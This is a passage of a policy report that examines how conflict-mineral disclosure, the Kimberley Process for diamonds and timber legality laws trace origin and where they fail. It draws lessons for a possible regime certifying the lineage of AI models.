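The smelters' cooperation is voluntary. Some have left the audit programmes, arguing that the American rule doesn't apply to many of their customers.

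### How tags end up on smuggled ore

Smelters need their own evidence of where ore was mined, which for 3T minerals is usually a tag. Government-led teams first inspect a mine for armed groups and child labour. If the mine passes, its ore goes into tagged bags, and each bag's tag number accompanies it through traders and exporters to the smelter. The largest tagging scheme is ITSCI, which the tin industry set up in Congo just before the Dodd-Frank Act passed and then extended across the region.

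A tag identifies a bag but doesn't prove where the ore inside came from. If an approved pit produces two tonnes a month and a corrupt official issues tags for five, a trader can buy the spare tags, attach them to bags holding three tonnes of ore from a militia-controlled mine, and export the ore with genuine papers. An inspector who knew the pit's true output could catch this, but inspectors reached only about two-thirds of Congo's small-scale mines between 2017 and 2021, according to a Congolese official.

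In April 2022, the campaign group Global Witness reported that in North and South Kivu, ITSCI had let ore from unapproved mines, some occupied by armed groups, be tagged as if it came from approved ones. *Beyond Traceability* (2025), a study of chain-of-custody standards in mining, notes that the investigation linked this ore to products from Apple, Intel and Tesla. ITSCI rejected the accusations. One organisation that traces ore in Congo, Rwanda and Burundi, a description that fits ITSCI, reported 1,613 alleged incidents in a single year and classed 159 of them as highly serious. Those numbers could be cited as proof either that the monitoring works or that the tags don't. IMPACT reports that the Responsible Minerals Initiative eventually withdrew its recognition of ITSCI, after three years of talks about gaps in the scheme.

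The way ITSCI is funded gives miners a reason to avoid it. Businesses at the mining end provide about 80% of the money, while the brands that need the assurance have provided about 1%, a share ITSCI hopes to raise to 10%. A poor miner may find it cheaper to sell to a smuggler.

Tagging also depends on who controls the mining areas. In December 2023, a United Nations expert group reported that due diligence for 3T minerals had collapsed in one territory of North Kivu. By June 2024 the M23 rebels, whom Rwanda supports, were among the armed groups controlling the trade there and had captured Rubaya, one of the world's most important sources of coltan, the ore of tantalum. Some of the ore from the territory was going to Rwanda, whose recorded tantalum exports had risen by 50% in 2023. The UN group reported in December 2024 that M23 was taking about $800,000 a month in taxes on coltan, and that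 at least 150 tonnes of Rubaya coltan had crossed into Rwanda, where traders mixed it with local ore. After the ores are mixed, Rwandan papers cover the Rubaya coltan as well.

Just Security's *Getting Critical Minerals Certification and Due Diligence Right In the DRC-Rwanda Accord*, a practitioner's critique from 2026, argues that companies have turned due diligence into paperwork and that auditors seldom examine purchasing decisions. It quotes a mining executive who complained that illicit minerals "somehow" get into supply chains, and responds that people choose to buy them. That criticism seems fair to a trader in Rwanda who accepts suspicious ore, but less fair to a pump maker in Ohio separated from that trader by several tiers of suppliers.

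### Did the law make Congo more violent?

Several economists have concluded that the law did harm. Most of their studies compare how violence changed in the places the law should have affected most with how it changed elsewhere.

*Resource Cursed or Policy Cursed?* (Parker and Vadheim, 2017) compares territories in eastern Congo up to 2012. It counts a territory as affected if it fell under the Congolese government's mining ban of 2010–11 or contained a mine in the conflict zones on a US State Department map. Looting and other violence against civilians became more likely in those territories after July 2010. The paper draws on the economist Mancur Olson's idea of the "stationary bandit". A militia that taxes a mine has some interest in keeping the miners alive and working, but if the mine stops paying, the militia may start robbing villages.

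*More legislation, more violence?* (Stoop, Verpoorten and van der Windt, 2018) separated territories by what people mined there. Battles, looting and attacks on civilians increased in territories with an average number of gold mines. The paper suggests that armed groups left the 3T mines for gold, which is easier to smuggle and harder to trace.

*Good Intentions Gone Bad?* (Bloem, 2023) made a wider comparison, of Congo and its neighbours with African countries the law did not cover. The probability of conflict in Congo roughly doubled through 2016. The number of workers at the 3T mines in the study also fell by 42% to 51%, which may have made joining an armed group more attractive.

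In *Unintended Consequences of Sanctions for Human Rights* (2016), Parker, Foltz and Elsea compared infant deaths near the targeted mines with those elsewhere, before and after the law. They estimate that the law raised the probability of infant death near the mines by at least 143%, probably because mothers could afford less health care.

GAO's own 2024 analysis, covering 2004 to 2022, found no evidence that the rule had reduced violence. Violence had spread around gold mines, but not similarly around 3T mines. In *The Dodd-Frank Act’s Persistent Effect on Violence*, Rockmore, Rudstein and colleagues (2026) estimate that a violent event became 69% more likely in an affected territory with an average number of gold mines. Their data, period and method are essentially the same as GAO's, so the two results should count as one piece of evidence.

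The SEC's staff objected strongly, in a letter that GAO printed with its report. Their main complaint was about timing. GAO and most of the academic studies date the law's effect from July 2010, but no company had to disclose anything until June 2014. In between came several events that could explain the violence:

- Congo's president banned small-scale mining in three provinces from September 2010 to March 2011. Some observers believe that a mass rape in a mining area prompted the ban, in which case the American law may not have caused it.
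- From April 2011, large electronics companies refused to buy 3T metal from smelters that could not prove their ore was free of links to the conflict.
- M23 fought its first rebellion in 2012 and 2013, around the city of Goma in North Kivu.

The staff also argued that the method needs places the law did not affect, and eastern Congo has none because miners and militias could move between territories.

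Rockmore and colleagues reply that 2010 is the right starting point because governments and companies changed their behaviour as soon as the law passed. But their own graphs weaken the case against disclosure itself. Violence in the two groups of territories diverges after July 2010, with no visible jump in 2014, so whatever went wrong had apparently begun before anyone filed a disclosure form. The territories defined as affected also include every territory under the mining ban, so Parker and Vadheim's study, which ends in 2012, can hardly separate the law's effect from the ban's. The ban is a weaker explanation for an effect that lasts until 2022, though M23's return in late 2021 could account for some of it.

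Baik and colleagues took 2014 as their starting point and got a different answer. They divided Africa into about 10,000 squares, each roughly 55 kilometres across, and compared mining areas with other areas, inside and outside the countries the law covers. After disclosure began, conflict in the covered countries' mining areas fell by about 35% relative to the rest. In eastern Congo, conflict declined in territories with many 3T mines, but there was weak evidence that it increased where gold mining was common.

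Rockmore and colleagues point out that these data begin in 2010, so the whole comparison takes place after the law passed. This is a serious limitation because, if the boycott caused a surge in violence and trade then partly recovered, a fall after 2014 could be a return towards normal. They also note that a new local monitoring project greatly increased the number of recorded attacks in eastern Congo after 2017. This objection seems weaker, because more complete records would usually hide a real decline rather than create a false one.

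Both sets of results could be right. Most plausibly, the sudden loss of buyers did damage after 2010, and the slower certification of smelters later did some good at 3T mines. The evidence is stronger for the damage than for the benefit, and in neither case does it isolate the effect of publishing a report.

### Leaving a region is easier than checking it

Companies stopped buying from Congo even though Section 1502 did not require them to. They could not distinguish mines controlled by militias from neighboring mines, and avoiding both cost them little. Their withdrawal hurt miners who had no connection to any armed group.

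A lineage rule could produce the same reaction. A hospital that had to report a banned developer anywhere in a model's ancestry might refuse every model with an undocumented parent, or every open-weight model from China. Birch's maker could lose its customers even if Alder were lawful. The harm would be far smaller than lost wages in a poor mining town, but buyers would have the same incentive. It would be strongest in the first years, before anyone had built a way to clear honest suppliers. In Congo the boycott began in 2011, and at the end of 2014 most of the smelters that companies named still had no certificate.

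### Where disclosure worked

The clearest achievement is in the 3T trade. In a 2017 cable cited by GAO, the State Department reported that due diligence and tracing had reduced armed groups' presence and crime around 3T mines, but that conflict around gold mines had not fallen. The UN experts also found that armed groups had fewer chances to profit from 3T minerals as tracing spread. A 2020 study that compared similar communities found less interference by soldiers where tracing schemes operated, although residents did not feel safer.

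The law also helped create the procedures that other regimes now borrow. Just Security's *Transparency for Minerals is Essential, and No One Can Go It Alone* credits it with speeding up the OECD's 2011 minerals guidance. Some companies have since extended their inquiries to cobalt, which the rule does not cover.

The same law achieved very little for gold in the same region. The 3T ores are bulky and leave the mine with surrounding rock that can help identify their origin. They also pass through smelters whose customers include large American-listed companies that can threaten to buy elsewhere. Gold, by contrast, is valuable enough to carry across a border in a pocket, and anyone with a small furnace can melt it. Most Congolese gold goes to jewellery markets in the Middle East and Asia, outside the SEC's reach. Legal export from small mines costs 12% or 19% of the gold's value, depending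 on the province, and smuggling avoids most of that.

Disclosure therefore had some effect where a few processors depended on customers who cared about the minerals' origin, and where someone had recorded that origin before processing erased it. Open-weight models are more like gold. People can send them across borders for free, anyone with modest equipment can rework them, and many of their users are outside any one regulator's jurisdiction.

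## The Kimberley Process: government certificates for diamonds

The Kimberley Process makes governments responsible for recording where diamonds come from. It tries to record origin earlier than the smelter audits do, when a rough (uncut) diamond first leaves the country where it was mined. Southern African producer states began the talks in Kimberley, South Africa, in May 2000, after rebels in Angola, Sierra Leone and elsewhere had used diamonds to fund wars. The scheme has run since January 2003. According to the Kimberley Process' *Find answers to the big challenges we face*, it has 60 participants representing 86 countries (the European Union counts as one participant), including all the major producers, exporters and importers.

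### From the mine to the jeweller

Suppose an exporter in a member country has bought 1,000 carats of rough diamonds, about 200 grams, from small-scale miners. The Kimberley Process core document (reproduced on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database) requires the government to have "internal controls" that keep conflict diamonds out of the country's exports, but lets the government design them. It recommends, but does not require, that miners be licensed and that traders keep sales records for five years.

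The exporter takes the stones to a government office, which issues a numbered, forgery-resistant certificate. The certificate lists the parcel's weight, its value in dollars, the exporter and importer, and the country of origin if all the stones share one. The parcel then travels in a tamper-resistant container. At the destination, perhaps Antwerp, an official checks the certificate and sends back a confirmation with the certificate number and the weight received. The Kimberley Process also recommends opening the container to inspect the stones.

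Governments also publish their imports and exports every quarter and their mines' production twice a year. If a country with no stockpile mines 300,000 carats in a year and exports 360,000 as its own, at least 60,000 must have come from somewhere else. This check works only if the production figure is independent of the export figure. Where thousands of miners sell to travelling buyers, officials may have to estimate production almost entirely from exports, and then the two figures will always agree.

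Members can send a review mission to a country that seems to be breaking the rules, but only if that country consents. The mission's report goes on a restricted part of the scheme's website.

Government controls end once the stones are cut and polished. After that, the industry relies on its own System of Warranties, in which each seller declares on the invoice that the diamonds are conflict-free, based on "personal knowledge and/or written guarantees" from the supplier. Nkomfe (2026), in *Diamond council reminds industry revised System of Warranties deadline is nearing*, reports that a revised declaration covers rough stones, polished stones and jewellery, with a transition period ending on 21 September 2026. IMPACT objects that companies assess themselves and typically treat the Kimberley certificate as their proof of origin. The trader, the cutter and the jeweller therefore pass along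 the same guarantee, and none of them adds to the evidence the first government office had.

Forged certificates are a minor problem. Angola's first certificate, in 1998, was a photocopied form with no security features, but by 2000 Sierra Leone had one that the US Secret Service had tested for flaws and approved. The World Diamond Council's *Although False KP Certificates Are Rare* explains that most fakes today are digital files that swindlers send to gullible buyers, and that officials identify them easily. Genuine certificates for the wrong stones are much harder to catch. The only assurance every certificate must contain is that the stones "have been handled in accordance with" the scheme's provisions, and an official can sign that without knowing which pit they came from.

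### Parcels of mixed origin

Before 2003, only mining countries issued diamond certificates, which certified origin. The Kimberley scheme also needed certificates from trading countries such as Belgium, Israel and India. Van Bockstael, in *Why Kimberley Process Certificates Lack a Standard Format and Layout*, recalls a proposal to give countries without mines a separate "Certificate of Legitimacy". The members chose a single certificate for all shipments, so a Kimberley certificate is not necessarily a certificate of origin.

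This matters most in the trading hubs. A dealer in Dubai might import 1,000 carats from one country and 3,000 from another, sort them all by size, colour and quality, and re-export them in four boxes. Each box now holds stones from both countries and travels on a "mixed origin" certificate, which need not name either. IPIS's *A tale of two diamond certification schemes*, a briefing by the Belgian research institute that surveyed Congo's mines, found such certificates on more than 65% of the rough traded worldwide in 2023, by volume. (A stone counts again each time it crosses a border, so the share of individual stones with mixed papers could be quite different.)

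Dealers have honest reasons to mix diamonds from different countries. DTC, the sales arm of the mining company De Beers, combines rough diamonds from Botswana, Canada, Namibia and South Africa because its customers want consistent assortments. On paper this is a segregated chain of custody, but a dealer who adds 50 smuggled carats to 4,000 legal ones has to hide a discrepancy of only about 1% in the books. Inspecting the stones would not expose the smuggling, because even the best expert cannot tell mixed stones apart by origin, as ODI, a British think tank, notes in a case study.

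Experts can judge the origin of diamonds better when nobody has sorted the parcel yet. Van Bockstael, in *How Diamond Footprints Found Their Way into the Kimberley Process Toolbox*, describes a method that the scheme's specialists use. They sieve and weigh a mine's or region's output to get its spread of sizes, have experienced sorters grade the quality, and record which crystal shapes are common. They then compare this statistical profile, or "footprint", with an export shipment. If the large, good stones are missing, someone has probably smuggled them out to avoid tax. An unexpected range of sizes or qualities suggests that the parcel includes stones from elsewhere. The comparison needs a large shipment, or preferably about five weeks' worth of shipments, and it stops working once a trading hub has sorted the stones and combined them with others.

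The method has produced some results. In 2006 a United Nations panel accused Ghana of certifying diamonds smuggled from Côte d'Ivoire, which was under embargo. The scheme then had Ghana photograph every shipment so that outside experts could establish its footprint. In 2009, shipments from Guinea matched the footprint of Marange, a diamond field in Zimbabwe about 6,000 kilometres away.

### Who counts as a rebel

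The Kimberley Process defines a conflict diamond as a rough diamond that rebel movements or their allies use to fund a war against a legitimate government. This definition excludes polished diamonds and diamonds that fund a government's own violence.

The second gap became clear at Marange, a diamond field in Zimbabwe. In late 2008, the country's army drove thousands of small-scale miners off the field and, according to Human Rights Watch, killed more than 200 people. Because the soldiers served a recognised government that belonged to the scheme, the stones did not count as conflict diamonds. The scheme restricted Marange exports in 2009 because of smuggling and poor controls, not the killings.

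Members then argued for two years about when to let the exports resume. *Zimbabwe Diamonds Fail to Get Conflict-Free Approval* (Omar, 2010) describes a meeting in June 2010 that ended in stalemate, with Zimbabwe threatening to sell its millions of carats anyway. In March 2011 the scheme's chairman, Mathieu Yamba of the Democratic Republic of Congo, cleared the exports with immediate effect. According to *Zimbabwe diamonds saga takes another twist* (Rukuni, 2011), the United States threatened to act against buyers because one of the mining partners was under American sanctions. That November the full membership approved exports from several Marange mines. Global Witness, whose investigations had helped bring about the scheme, walked out a month later, complaining that the members would not confront violence by governments and that most consumers still could not tell where their diamonds came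 from. IMPACT also left, in 2017.

The definition fitted the wars of the 1990s, but IPIS finds that government forces and private guards at industrial mines have caused most diamond-related violence in recent years. Section 1532, the American ban on DeepSeek's models, could become outdated in a similar way, because it names the developer that worried Congress in 2025.

### Suspending the Central African Republic

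The scheme's most serious penalty is exclusion, since members may not trade rough diamonds with non-members. It suspended the Central African Republic in 2013, after a rebel coalition had seized the capital. The definition of conflict diamonds clearly applied and the members agreed, so this is where the scheme should have worked best.

But diamonds are small, the Central African Republic's borders are long, and all of its neighbours with diamond mines could issue certificates. A buyer could carry stones across the border and have a dealer there declare them as local, which got them genuine certificates. In the NZ Herald, Michael Gibb of Global Witness describes Central African stones "passed off as being from neighbouring countries". IPIS's *Why the Kimberley Process is not the answer*, published jointly with IMPACT and other critics, concludes that the scheme stopped only a handful of shipments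 from the Central African Republic and Côte d'Ivoire. Hundreds of thousands of carats that met the scheme's own definition of conflict diamonds reached buyers abroad.

The suspension also closed the legal market to miners in areas the rebels did not control. From 2015 the scheme let some western zones export again, and its experts compared each shipment with the footprint of western production to keep eastern stones out. Smuggling remained attractive, and the Russian mercenary group Wagner joined the trade. The Kimberley Process Civil Society Coalition's *No remedy for a broken Kimberley Process* (2025) concludes that embargoes without strong accompanying measures "fuel smuggling and violence instead of stopping them".

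In November 2024 the members readmitted the whole country. Ahmed bin Sulayem, the Emirati who chaired the scheme at the time, argues that a monitored legal trade is better than unregulated smuggling. That seems right, although it implies that expulsion had failed to control the stones. Expelling a country from a market for certified AI models would probably be even less effective, because people can transfer files without carrying them across a border.

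### One veto is enough

Only governments vote in the Kimberley Process, and they decide by consensus. A single objection can block a change to the definition of conflict diamonds, a finding that a country's stones meet that definition, or the choice of a chair. The diamond industry and campaign groups attend as observers.

Members have tried several times to widen the definition. IDEX Online's *WDC Chief* lists failed attempts in 2019, after the president of the World Diamond Council, which represents the industry, called agreement tantalisingly close, and in 2022, after the next president told delegates that failure was "not an option".

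The attempt at the Dubai plenary in November 2025 came closer. JCK's *Kimberley Process Meeting Ends With “Everybody Frustrated”* (2025) describes a text that would have added violence by militias, mercenaries, criminal networks, private security companies and other non-state groups. Thirty countries backed it, including every African government present. The EU, Britain, Canada, Australia, Switzerland and Ukraine refused because it left out violence by states. African producers rejected the words "state actors", which they saw as a threat to their sovereignty, and many delegates suspected that the EU had Russia in mind.

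Governments that wanted a broader definition therefore vetoed a proposal for one. Hans Merket, a researcher at IPIS, told JCK that the EU would never accept a new definition in a scheme that certifies Russian diamonds as conflict-free. The Civil Society Coalition refused to blame either camp and reported that vetoes "came from all sides". The meeting also failed to choose a chair for 2026, after Israel had blocked Qatar.

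The members met again in New Delhi from 30 November to 4 December 2026. The industry's new president, Ronnie VanderLinden, opened by asking for "a decision on two words", but the members did not reach one. IDEX Online's *KP Again Fails to Agree on New Conflict Diamond Definition* reports that he will ask Ghana, the next chair, to take up the question. The plenary issued no final communiqué.

An international certification scheme for AI models would need China and the United States as members, since most large base models come from one or the other. If the scheme copied the Kimberley Process's consensus rule, each country could veto any finding against its own developers.

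### Under 1% of what?

Supporters of the scheme usually point to the near-disappearance of conflict diamonds. Bin Sulayem's *Indispensable integrity* puts their share of the world market at between 4% and 15% before the scheme and under 1% today. South Africa's mining minister claimed in 2013 that 99% of traded diamonds were conflict-free (SAnews, *Kimberly Process reforms to curb conflict diamond trade*). The scheme's website puts conflict diamonds at less than 0.1% of production and attributes this estimate to the scheme itself and the United Nations.

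These numbers cannot come from testing stones, because no accepted test exists. They depend almost entirely on the definition. Since 2003 the scheme has applied the label to only two situations, in Côte d'Ivoire and the Central African Republic, both of them small producers. In 2012, the last full year before its suspension, the Central African Republic mined roughly 366,000 carats out of about 128 million worldwide, by the scheme's own statistics:

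366,000 ÷ 128,000,000 ≈ 0.3%

So even if rebels had taken every stone in the country, more than 99% of the world's diamonds could still have counted as conflict-free under the scheme. No country's diamonds have carried the conflict label since the readmission in 2024. If the definition covered governments that wage war on their neighbours, Russia alone, which produces about a third of the world's diamonds, would raise the conflict share to more than 30%.

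Conflict diamonds have declined since the 1990s mostly because the wars ended. Those in Angola and Sierra Leone ended in 2002, before the first Kimberley certificate was issued, and Liberia's ended during the scheme's first year. The United Nations embargoes that began in 1998, with their certificates of origin, may have weakened the rebels, but so did military defeat, and the two effects are hard to separate. The Kimberley scheme may have done more to support the recovery afterwards. Sierra Leone's legal diamond exports have grown a hundredfold since the war, though they started from almost nothing and would surely have risen in peacetime without the scheme.

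### What governments can and cannot vouch for

The better argument for the scheme is its reach. Bin Sulayem stresses that its rules have the force of national law, whereas due diligence standards often depend on companies' goodwill, and that so many sovereign states would not have joined without consensus decision-making. Bin Sulayem also runs Dubai's commodities hub, which benefits from the trade in mixed parcels. Nearly every country with a stake in rough diamonds belongs to the scheme, so a country that is excluded loses almost all of the legal market. Few conflict-mineral programmes have a comparable sanction. Even IPIS values the scheme's statistics and the forum it provides.

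IPIS and its co-authors reply that governments are poor judges of their own certificates. An official who reports a smuggling problem casts doubt on every parcel the country has exported, so many officials prefer not to look for problems. Companies face no independent audits that could contradict the officials. Peer review should fill the gap, but the Civil Society Coalition reports that some countries have gone 10 to 15 years without a visit and that others don't file their annual reports.

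The certificate may also have displaced better checks. According to a 2024 IPIS briefing, the scheme's chair stopped work nearly a decade earlier on a diamond supplement to the OECD's minerals guidance, arguing that the Kimberley Process already covered the subject. When Russia invaded Ukraine, the diamond trade had less experience tracing its suppliers than the tin trade did.

Both sides are partly right, because how well a government can certify diamonds depends on what its officials can see. They can inspect an industrial mine with a fence, a payroll and production records, so they can certify its output with some confidence, which they cannot do for stones that hundreds of diggers have sold to a travelling buyer. For models, officials could visit Alder's maker and examine its training records. Birch and Cedar would be more like the diggers' stones, because whoever issued their certificates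 would have little evidence besides the uploader's word, unless a technical test could confirm it.

### Tracing Russian stones

Russian diamonds carry valid Kimberley certificates, and the members have refused to discuss them. The EEAS's *Kimberley Process* (2025), a statement from the EU's diplomatic service, says that opponents prevented a debate at the Dubai plenary. The G7, a group of large rich democracies, therefore acted outside the scheme and banned direct imports of Russian diamonds from January 2024. In March it extended the ban to Russian stones of one carat or more polished in other countries, and in September it lowered the threshold to half a carat.

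A ban on stones polished elsewhere requires much more information than a certificate for a mixed parcel gives. More than 90% of the world's diamonds go to India for cutting, and a buyer in New York has to know which mine, or at least which country, a polished stone came from. The EU planned to register every rough diamond above half a carat on a blockchain, a shared database whose past entries are very hard to alter, and to follow it "from the mine to the finger". The National's *Diamonds may not be forever* (2024) describes how officials in Antwerp began asking for an invoice and proof of the mining country in addition to the Kimberley certificate.

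IMPACT cites reports that the tracing technology was not ready and that the G7 postponed its traceability requirements by almost a year, to January 2026. In the meantime, the United States let importers certify the country of mining themselves, which defeats most of the purpose of tracing. In August 2026 it also extended a waiver for stones that had left Russia before the ban. The waiver now expires on 1 September 2027, according to IDEX Online's *US Extends Russian Diamond Import Waiver to 2027*. RBC's *Минфин заявил о провале инициативы G7 по сертификации алмазов* (2026), an article on a Russian business site, reports the Russian finance ministry's view that the G7 has failed to set up a separate origin check and that Russia's market share makes one unworkable. The ministry has an obvious interest in saying so, but the postponement and self-certification give the claim some support.

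African producers worried that routing stones through Antwerp would disrupt a trade that often goes through Dubai. Buyers might also drop small-scale miners, who produce between 10% and 20% of the world's diamonds, because their stones are the hardest to trace. Buyers reacted the same way in eastern Congo after 2010, which hurt miners there.

Laboratories can help with part of the problem. Rapaport's *Diamond Source Certification* (2024), a paper from a diamond-price publisher, describes a Gemological Institute of America service that scans a rough stone and gives it a number. After cutting, the laboratory examines the polished stone to confirm whether it came from that rough stone. The laboratory does not need to know who handled the stone in between, so dealers can trade and mix scanned diamonds freely.

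The service can't determine where an unscanned diamond came from. Researchers are working on methods to determine an individual stone's origin from its properties, but the Kimberley Process reports that scientists don't agree on which works best. Even for a scanned stone, the laboratory relies on other evidence to identify the mine. If a smuggler submits a Russian diamond with convincing Angolan papers, even an accurate scan will link the polished gem to a false origin.

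## Timber: legality rules backed by laboratory tests

Wood keeps more evidence of its origin than smelted metal or a polished diamond. An oak plank still has the cells of an oak, and its chemistry reflects the rain and soil where the tree grew. An inspector can therefore check a timber seller's papers against the wood. This makes timber the closest precedent for a lineage regime that would combine suppliers' records with technical tests on a model's weights.

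### Who has to prove what

In 2008, the US Congress extended the Lacey Act, a wildlife law from 1900, to cover timber. It is now an offence to import wood harvested in violation of the source country's laws, and importers must declare the wood's scientific name, quantity and country of harvest.

The act does not tell importers how to investigate their suppliers, but their punishment depends on what they knew. An importer who knew that the wood was illegal can face a felony charge. One who didn't know, but would have with "due care", commits a misdemeanour. Either way, the prosecutor has to prove that the harvest was illegal, which can mean proving a breach of Russian forestry law in a Virginia court. The government can also seize illegal wood even if the importer took every care.

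The EU Timber Regulation, which took effect in March 2013, moved more of the burden to the importer. It banned illegal wood and required the company that first sold a batch of wood in the EU to run a due diligence system. That company had to collect information on the wood's species, origin and legality, assess the risk, and reduce any risk that was more than negligible. A company without such a system broke the law even if all its wood was legal, so an inspector could bring a case without knowing anything about the forest. Later traders only had to record whom they bought from and sold to.

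The EU also negotiated agreements with exporting countries under which an export licence replaces the importer's own inquiry into legality. Indonesia issued the first licences in November 2016. Private auditors check its forests and mills against Indonesian law, campaign groups monitor the auditors, and each shipment to the EU travels with a licence. The licence resembles a Kimberley certificate, except that private auditors, not the government, inspect the producers. The importer has very little left to check, so the scheme depends almost entirely on the quality of the Indonesian audits.

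The EU Deforestation Regulation of 2023 replaces the timber rules and also covers cattle, cocoa, coffee, palm oil, rubber and soya. The goods must be legal and must come from land that has not been deforested since the end of 2020. The company that first sells them in the EU must submit a statement with the coordinates of every plot that supplied them. Franca, Persson and colleagues (2025) note in *Mapping the limits to timber traceability at origin* that plots above four hectares need a full outline rather than a single point. An Indonesian licence still counts as proof of legality, but it doesn't show whether the land was deforested.

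| Law | What the company states about origin | What puts the company in breach |
|---|---|---|
| Lacey Act | Species and country of harvest | Illegal wood, or a false declaration |
| EU Timber Regulation | Species, country and sometimes region, kept on file | Illegal wood, or no due diligence system |
| EU Deforestation Regulation | Coordinates of every plot | Illegal or deforested origin, or no valid statement |

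The EU has postponed the Deforestation Regulation twice, from December 2024 to December 2025 and then to December 2026. With the second postponement, legislators removed books, newspapers and other printed products from the regulation, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's summary, *Deforestation Regulation officially postponed again* (2025). They also let the smallest producers file a simplified declaration and ordered the European Commission to review the paperwork by April 2026.

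The Commission published its review on 4 May 2026 and ruled out a third delay. The law firm Hogan Lovells puts expected compliance costs about 75% below those of the original rules, with the core duties unchanged. In July the Commission adopted a revised product list, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels adopts implementation measures for EU's Deforestation Regulation* (2026). Large and medium-sized companies must comply from 30 December 2026. Most small companies have until mid-2027, but those in the timber trade do not.

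No company had to comply before that date, so nobody has yet measured how well the regulation works. But Brazil has required loggers to report locations for years, and its records give some idea of the uses and limits of coordinates.

### Credits for trees that do not exist

Brazil has digitally tracked timber from its native forests since 2006. A landowner who wants to log submits an inventory of the trees on the plot. If officials approve the logging plan, they issue credits for the volume of each species that the owner may cut. Every load needs a transport document that uses up some of those credits. According to an official quoted in Mongabay's *Amazon fraud 101* (2024), wood without credits cannot reach the cities where people buy it.

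The credits cap how much legal wood a plot can supply. Criminals raise the cap by overstating the amount of valuable timber in the plot's inventory. Suppose 1,000 hectares of forest contain 700 cubic metres of ipê, an expensive hardwood. If the inventory lists 1,800 cubic metres, the owner receives credits for 1,100 cubic metres that do not exist. Loggers working illegally in an indigenous reserve can buy these credits and attach them to their own ipê. The documents are genuine and the volumes match. Some owners don't log their plots at all and obtain the permit only to sell the credits.

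The figures in this example are typical of Pará, one of Brazil's main timber-producing states. *Quantifying timber illegality risk in the Brazilian forest frontier* (Franca, Persson and colleagues, 2023) compared ipê volumes with the licensed areas and found an average of 1.8 cubic metres per hectare, while field measurements average 0.7.

A team led by Pedro Brancalion of the University of São Paulo had exposed the practice in 2018 by comparing 427 valid permits from 2012 to 2017 with a national forest inventory. More than 70% of the permits didn't match, as Kugler reports for the news site SciDev.Net. The errors were mostly in one direction and grew with the price of the wood, a pattern that honest mistakes would not produce. Greenpeace Brazil cited an earlier analysis from the same university, in which 77% of 586 inventories listed more ipê than probably occurs in nature. The two samples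 overlap in place and period, so the analyses provide little independent support for each other.

The national inventory dates from the 1970s, and loggers seek out forests rich in ipê, so a mismatch on its own could have an innocent explanation. The team therefore inspected the stumps. Fonseca (2018), writing for a Brazilian environmental news site, reports that nearly 40% of the trees listed as ipê belonged to cheaper species. More than 30% of the samples had exaggerated diameters. A small group of forest engineers had signed most of the distorted plans. Tanibuca, one of the cheaper species, looks so similar to ipê that people call it "poor man's ipê", though its sawdust is a different colour.

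Franca and colleagues looked for other ways in, using 1,262 permits and more than 309,000 transport records from 2009 to 2019. They found three:

- **Inflated inventories.** About 36% of the ipê came from valid permits that listed more of it per hectare than 99% of comparable forest plots contain.
- **Dead permits.** Another 16% entered the system on permits that officials had suspended or cancelled, or that lacked an activation date.
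- **Surplus at the sawmills.** Between 37% and 54% of the ipê in the supply chain could not be traced to any forest, because mills and traders sold more than their recorded purchases could have produced. The range is wide because nobody knows exactly how much of each log the mills waste.

Only about 19% of the ipê showed none of these signs. The rest was not necessarily illegal, since careless record-keeping can also produce a surplus. But officials already held all the data needed for the third finding, which came from comparing inputs with outputs, as an inspector would at a smelter. Kugler reports that Pará's environment secretariat had fewer than 60 staff, only some of whom monitored an area the size of Peru. Brancalion suggested a simple program to flag implausible inventories. Alternatively, he suggested, the government could admit that it couldn't guarantee the origin of timber and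 leave that to private certifiers.

### A place on a map

Coordinates make some of these lies easier to detect. In their 2025 study, Franca and colleagues matched 96% of the logs that entered Pará's legal supply chain to a location on a permit, then compared the permits with satellite images of logging. They could link at most 45% of the logged area to a permit. About 14% of the timber volume was recorded as coming from plots where the images showed no logging.

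Some plots may look untouched because clouds hid the logging or because careful loggers left few gaps in the canopy. But the reported timber per hectare was about the same on these plots as on the visibly logged ones, so careful logging probably doesn't explain most of them. The researchers think some owners probably never intended to cut all the wood they had permission for.

These results partly support the Deforestation Regulation. An inspector can check a declared plot against satellite images and fairly easily catch a seller who names a forest that was never logged. But if the seller names a plot that was logged and adds wood from elsewhere, the images will match the declaration. The coordinates identify a real forest but don't prove that the wood came from it. Similarly, a vendor could record the exact file name and checksum of a lawful base model and ship a model made from something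 else. An inspector has to examine the product to detect either substitution.

### What wood can reveal

Laboratories use three main methods, and each answers a different question.

*Wood anatomy* usually identifies a tree's genus, such as oak, but not its species, and almost never where it grew. An examiner cuts a clean surface, studies the cells under a hand lens and a microscope, and compares the pattern with published keys and a collection of identified samples.

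DNA can often separate species whose wood looks identical under a microscope. It can also indicate the region a tree came from, because populations that have bred separately for a long time differ slightly in their genes. *Harnessing Genomic Information for Identifying the Geographic Origin* applies this approach to five North American species. Heat and glue damage DNA, so plywood is much harder to test than a fresh log.

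*Stable isotopes* can indicate where a tree grew. Isotopes are atoms of the same element with slightly different weights, and their proportions vary from region to region. The hydrogen and oxygen in wood come from rainwater, whose isotope ratios change with latitude and distance from the sea. Laboratories often also measure trace elements, such as strontium and zinc, which trees take up from the soil. To infer origin from these measurements, laboratories need a map of what trees in different places contain, and such maps exist for few species. *Geographical Authentication of Aquilaria sinensis*, an isotope study of a Chinese tree, notes that reference data on origin cover only a small share of the timbers that matter most to enforcement.

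In *Fraud and misrepresentation in retail forest products exceeds U.S. forensic wood science*, Wiedenhoeft, Simeone and colleagues (2019) used wood anatomy to check the labels on products sold in American shops. They bought 73 products, including furniture, kitchen tools and guitars, from 29 large retailers and cut them into 183 specimens. The examiners did not know what the labels said. Forty labels named the wrong wood, and 15 misdescribed the type of product, typically by calling a veneer solid wood. Ten had both faults, so 45 of the 73 products, or 62%, were mislabelled.

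The researchers chose products that claimed to contain high-risk species, so the figure doesn't apply to American shops in general. About a fifth of the wrong names could have been honest confusion between similar trees. A wrong name doesn't make the wood illegal, and the researchers could not test origin because hardly any labels stated one. The result does show that large retailers with ample money to check their suppliers often didn't know what they were selling.

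The second half of the study is quoted less often and is more worrying for regulators. The researchers sent 55 known specimens to five American laboratories and consultants that had agreed to be tested. The best identified the correct genus for 76% of them. The worst scored 6%, partly because that participant attempted only ten specimens. The other four averaged about 80% on the domestic woods they attempted and about 50% on foreign woods, which account for most high-risk wood.

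There were also very few examiners. Those who answered a survey together identified about 830 specimens a year, at $50 to $200 each. The study estimates that they might be able to identify 2,500 a year, enough to test about 1,000 products. The United States imported more than 93 million pieces of wooden furniture in 2017, so even at that higher rate they could test only about one piece in 93,000.

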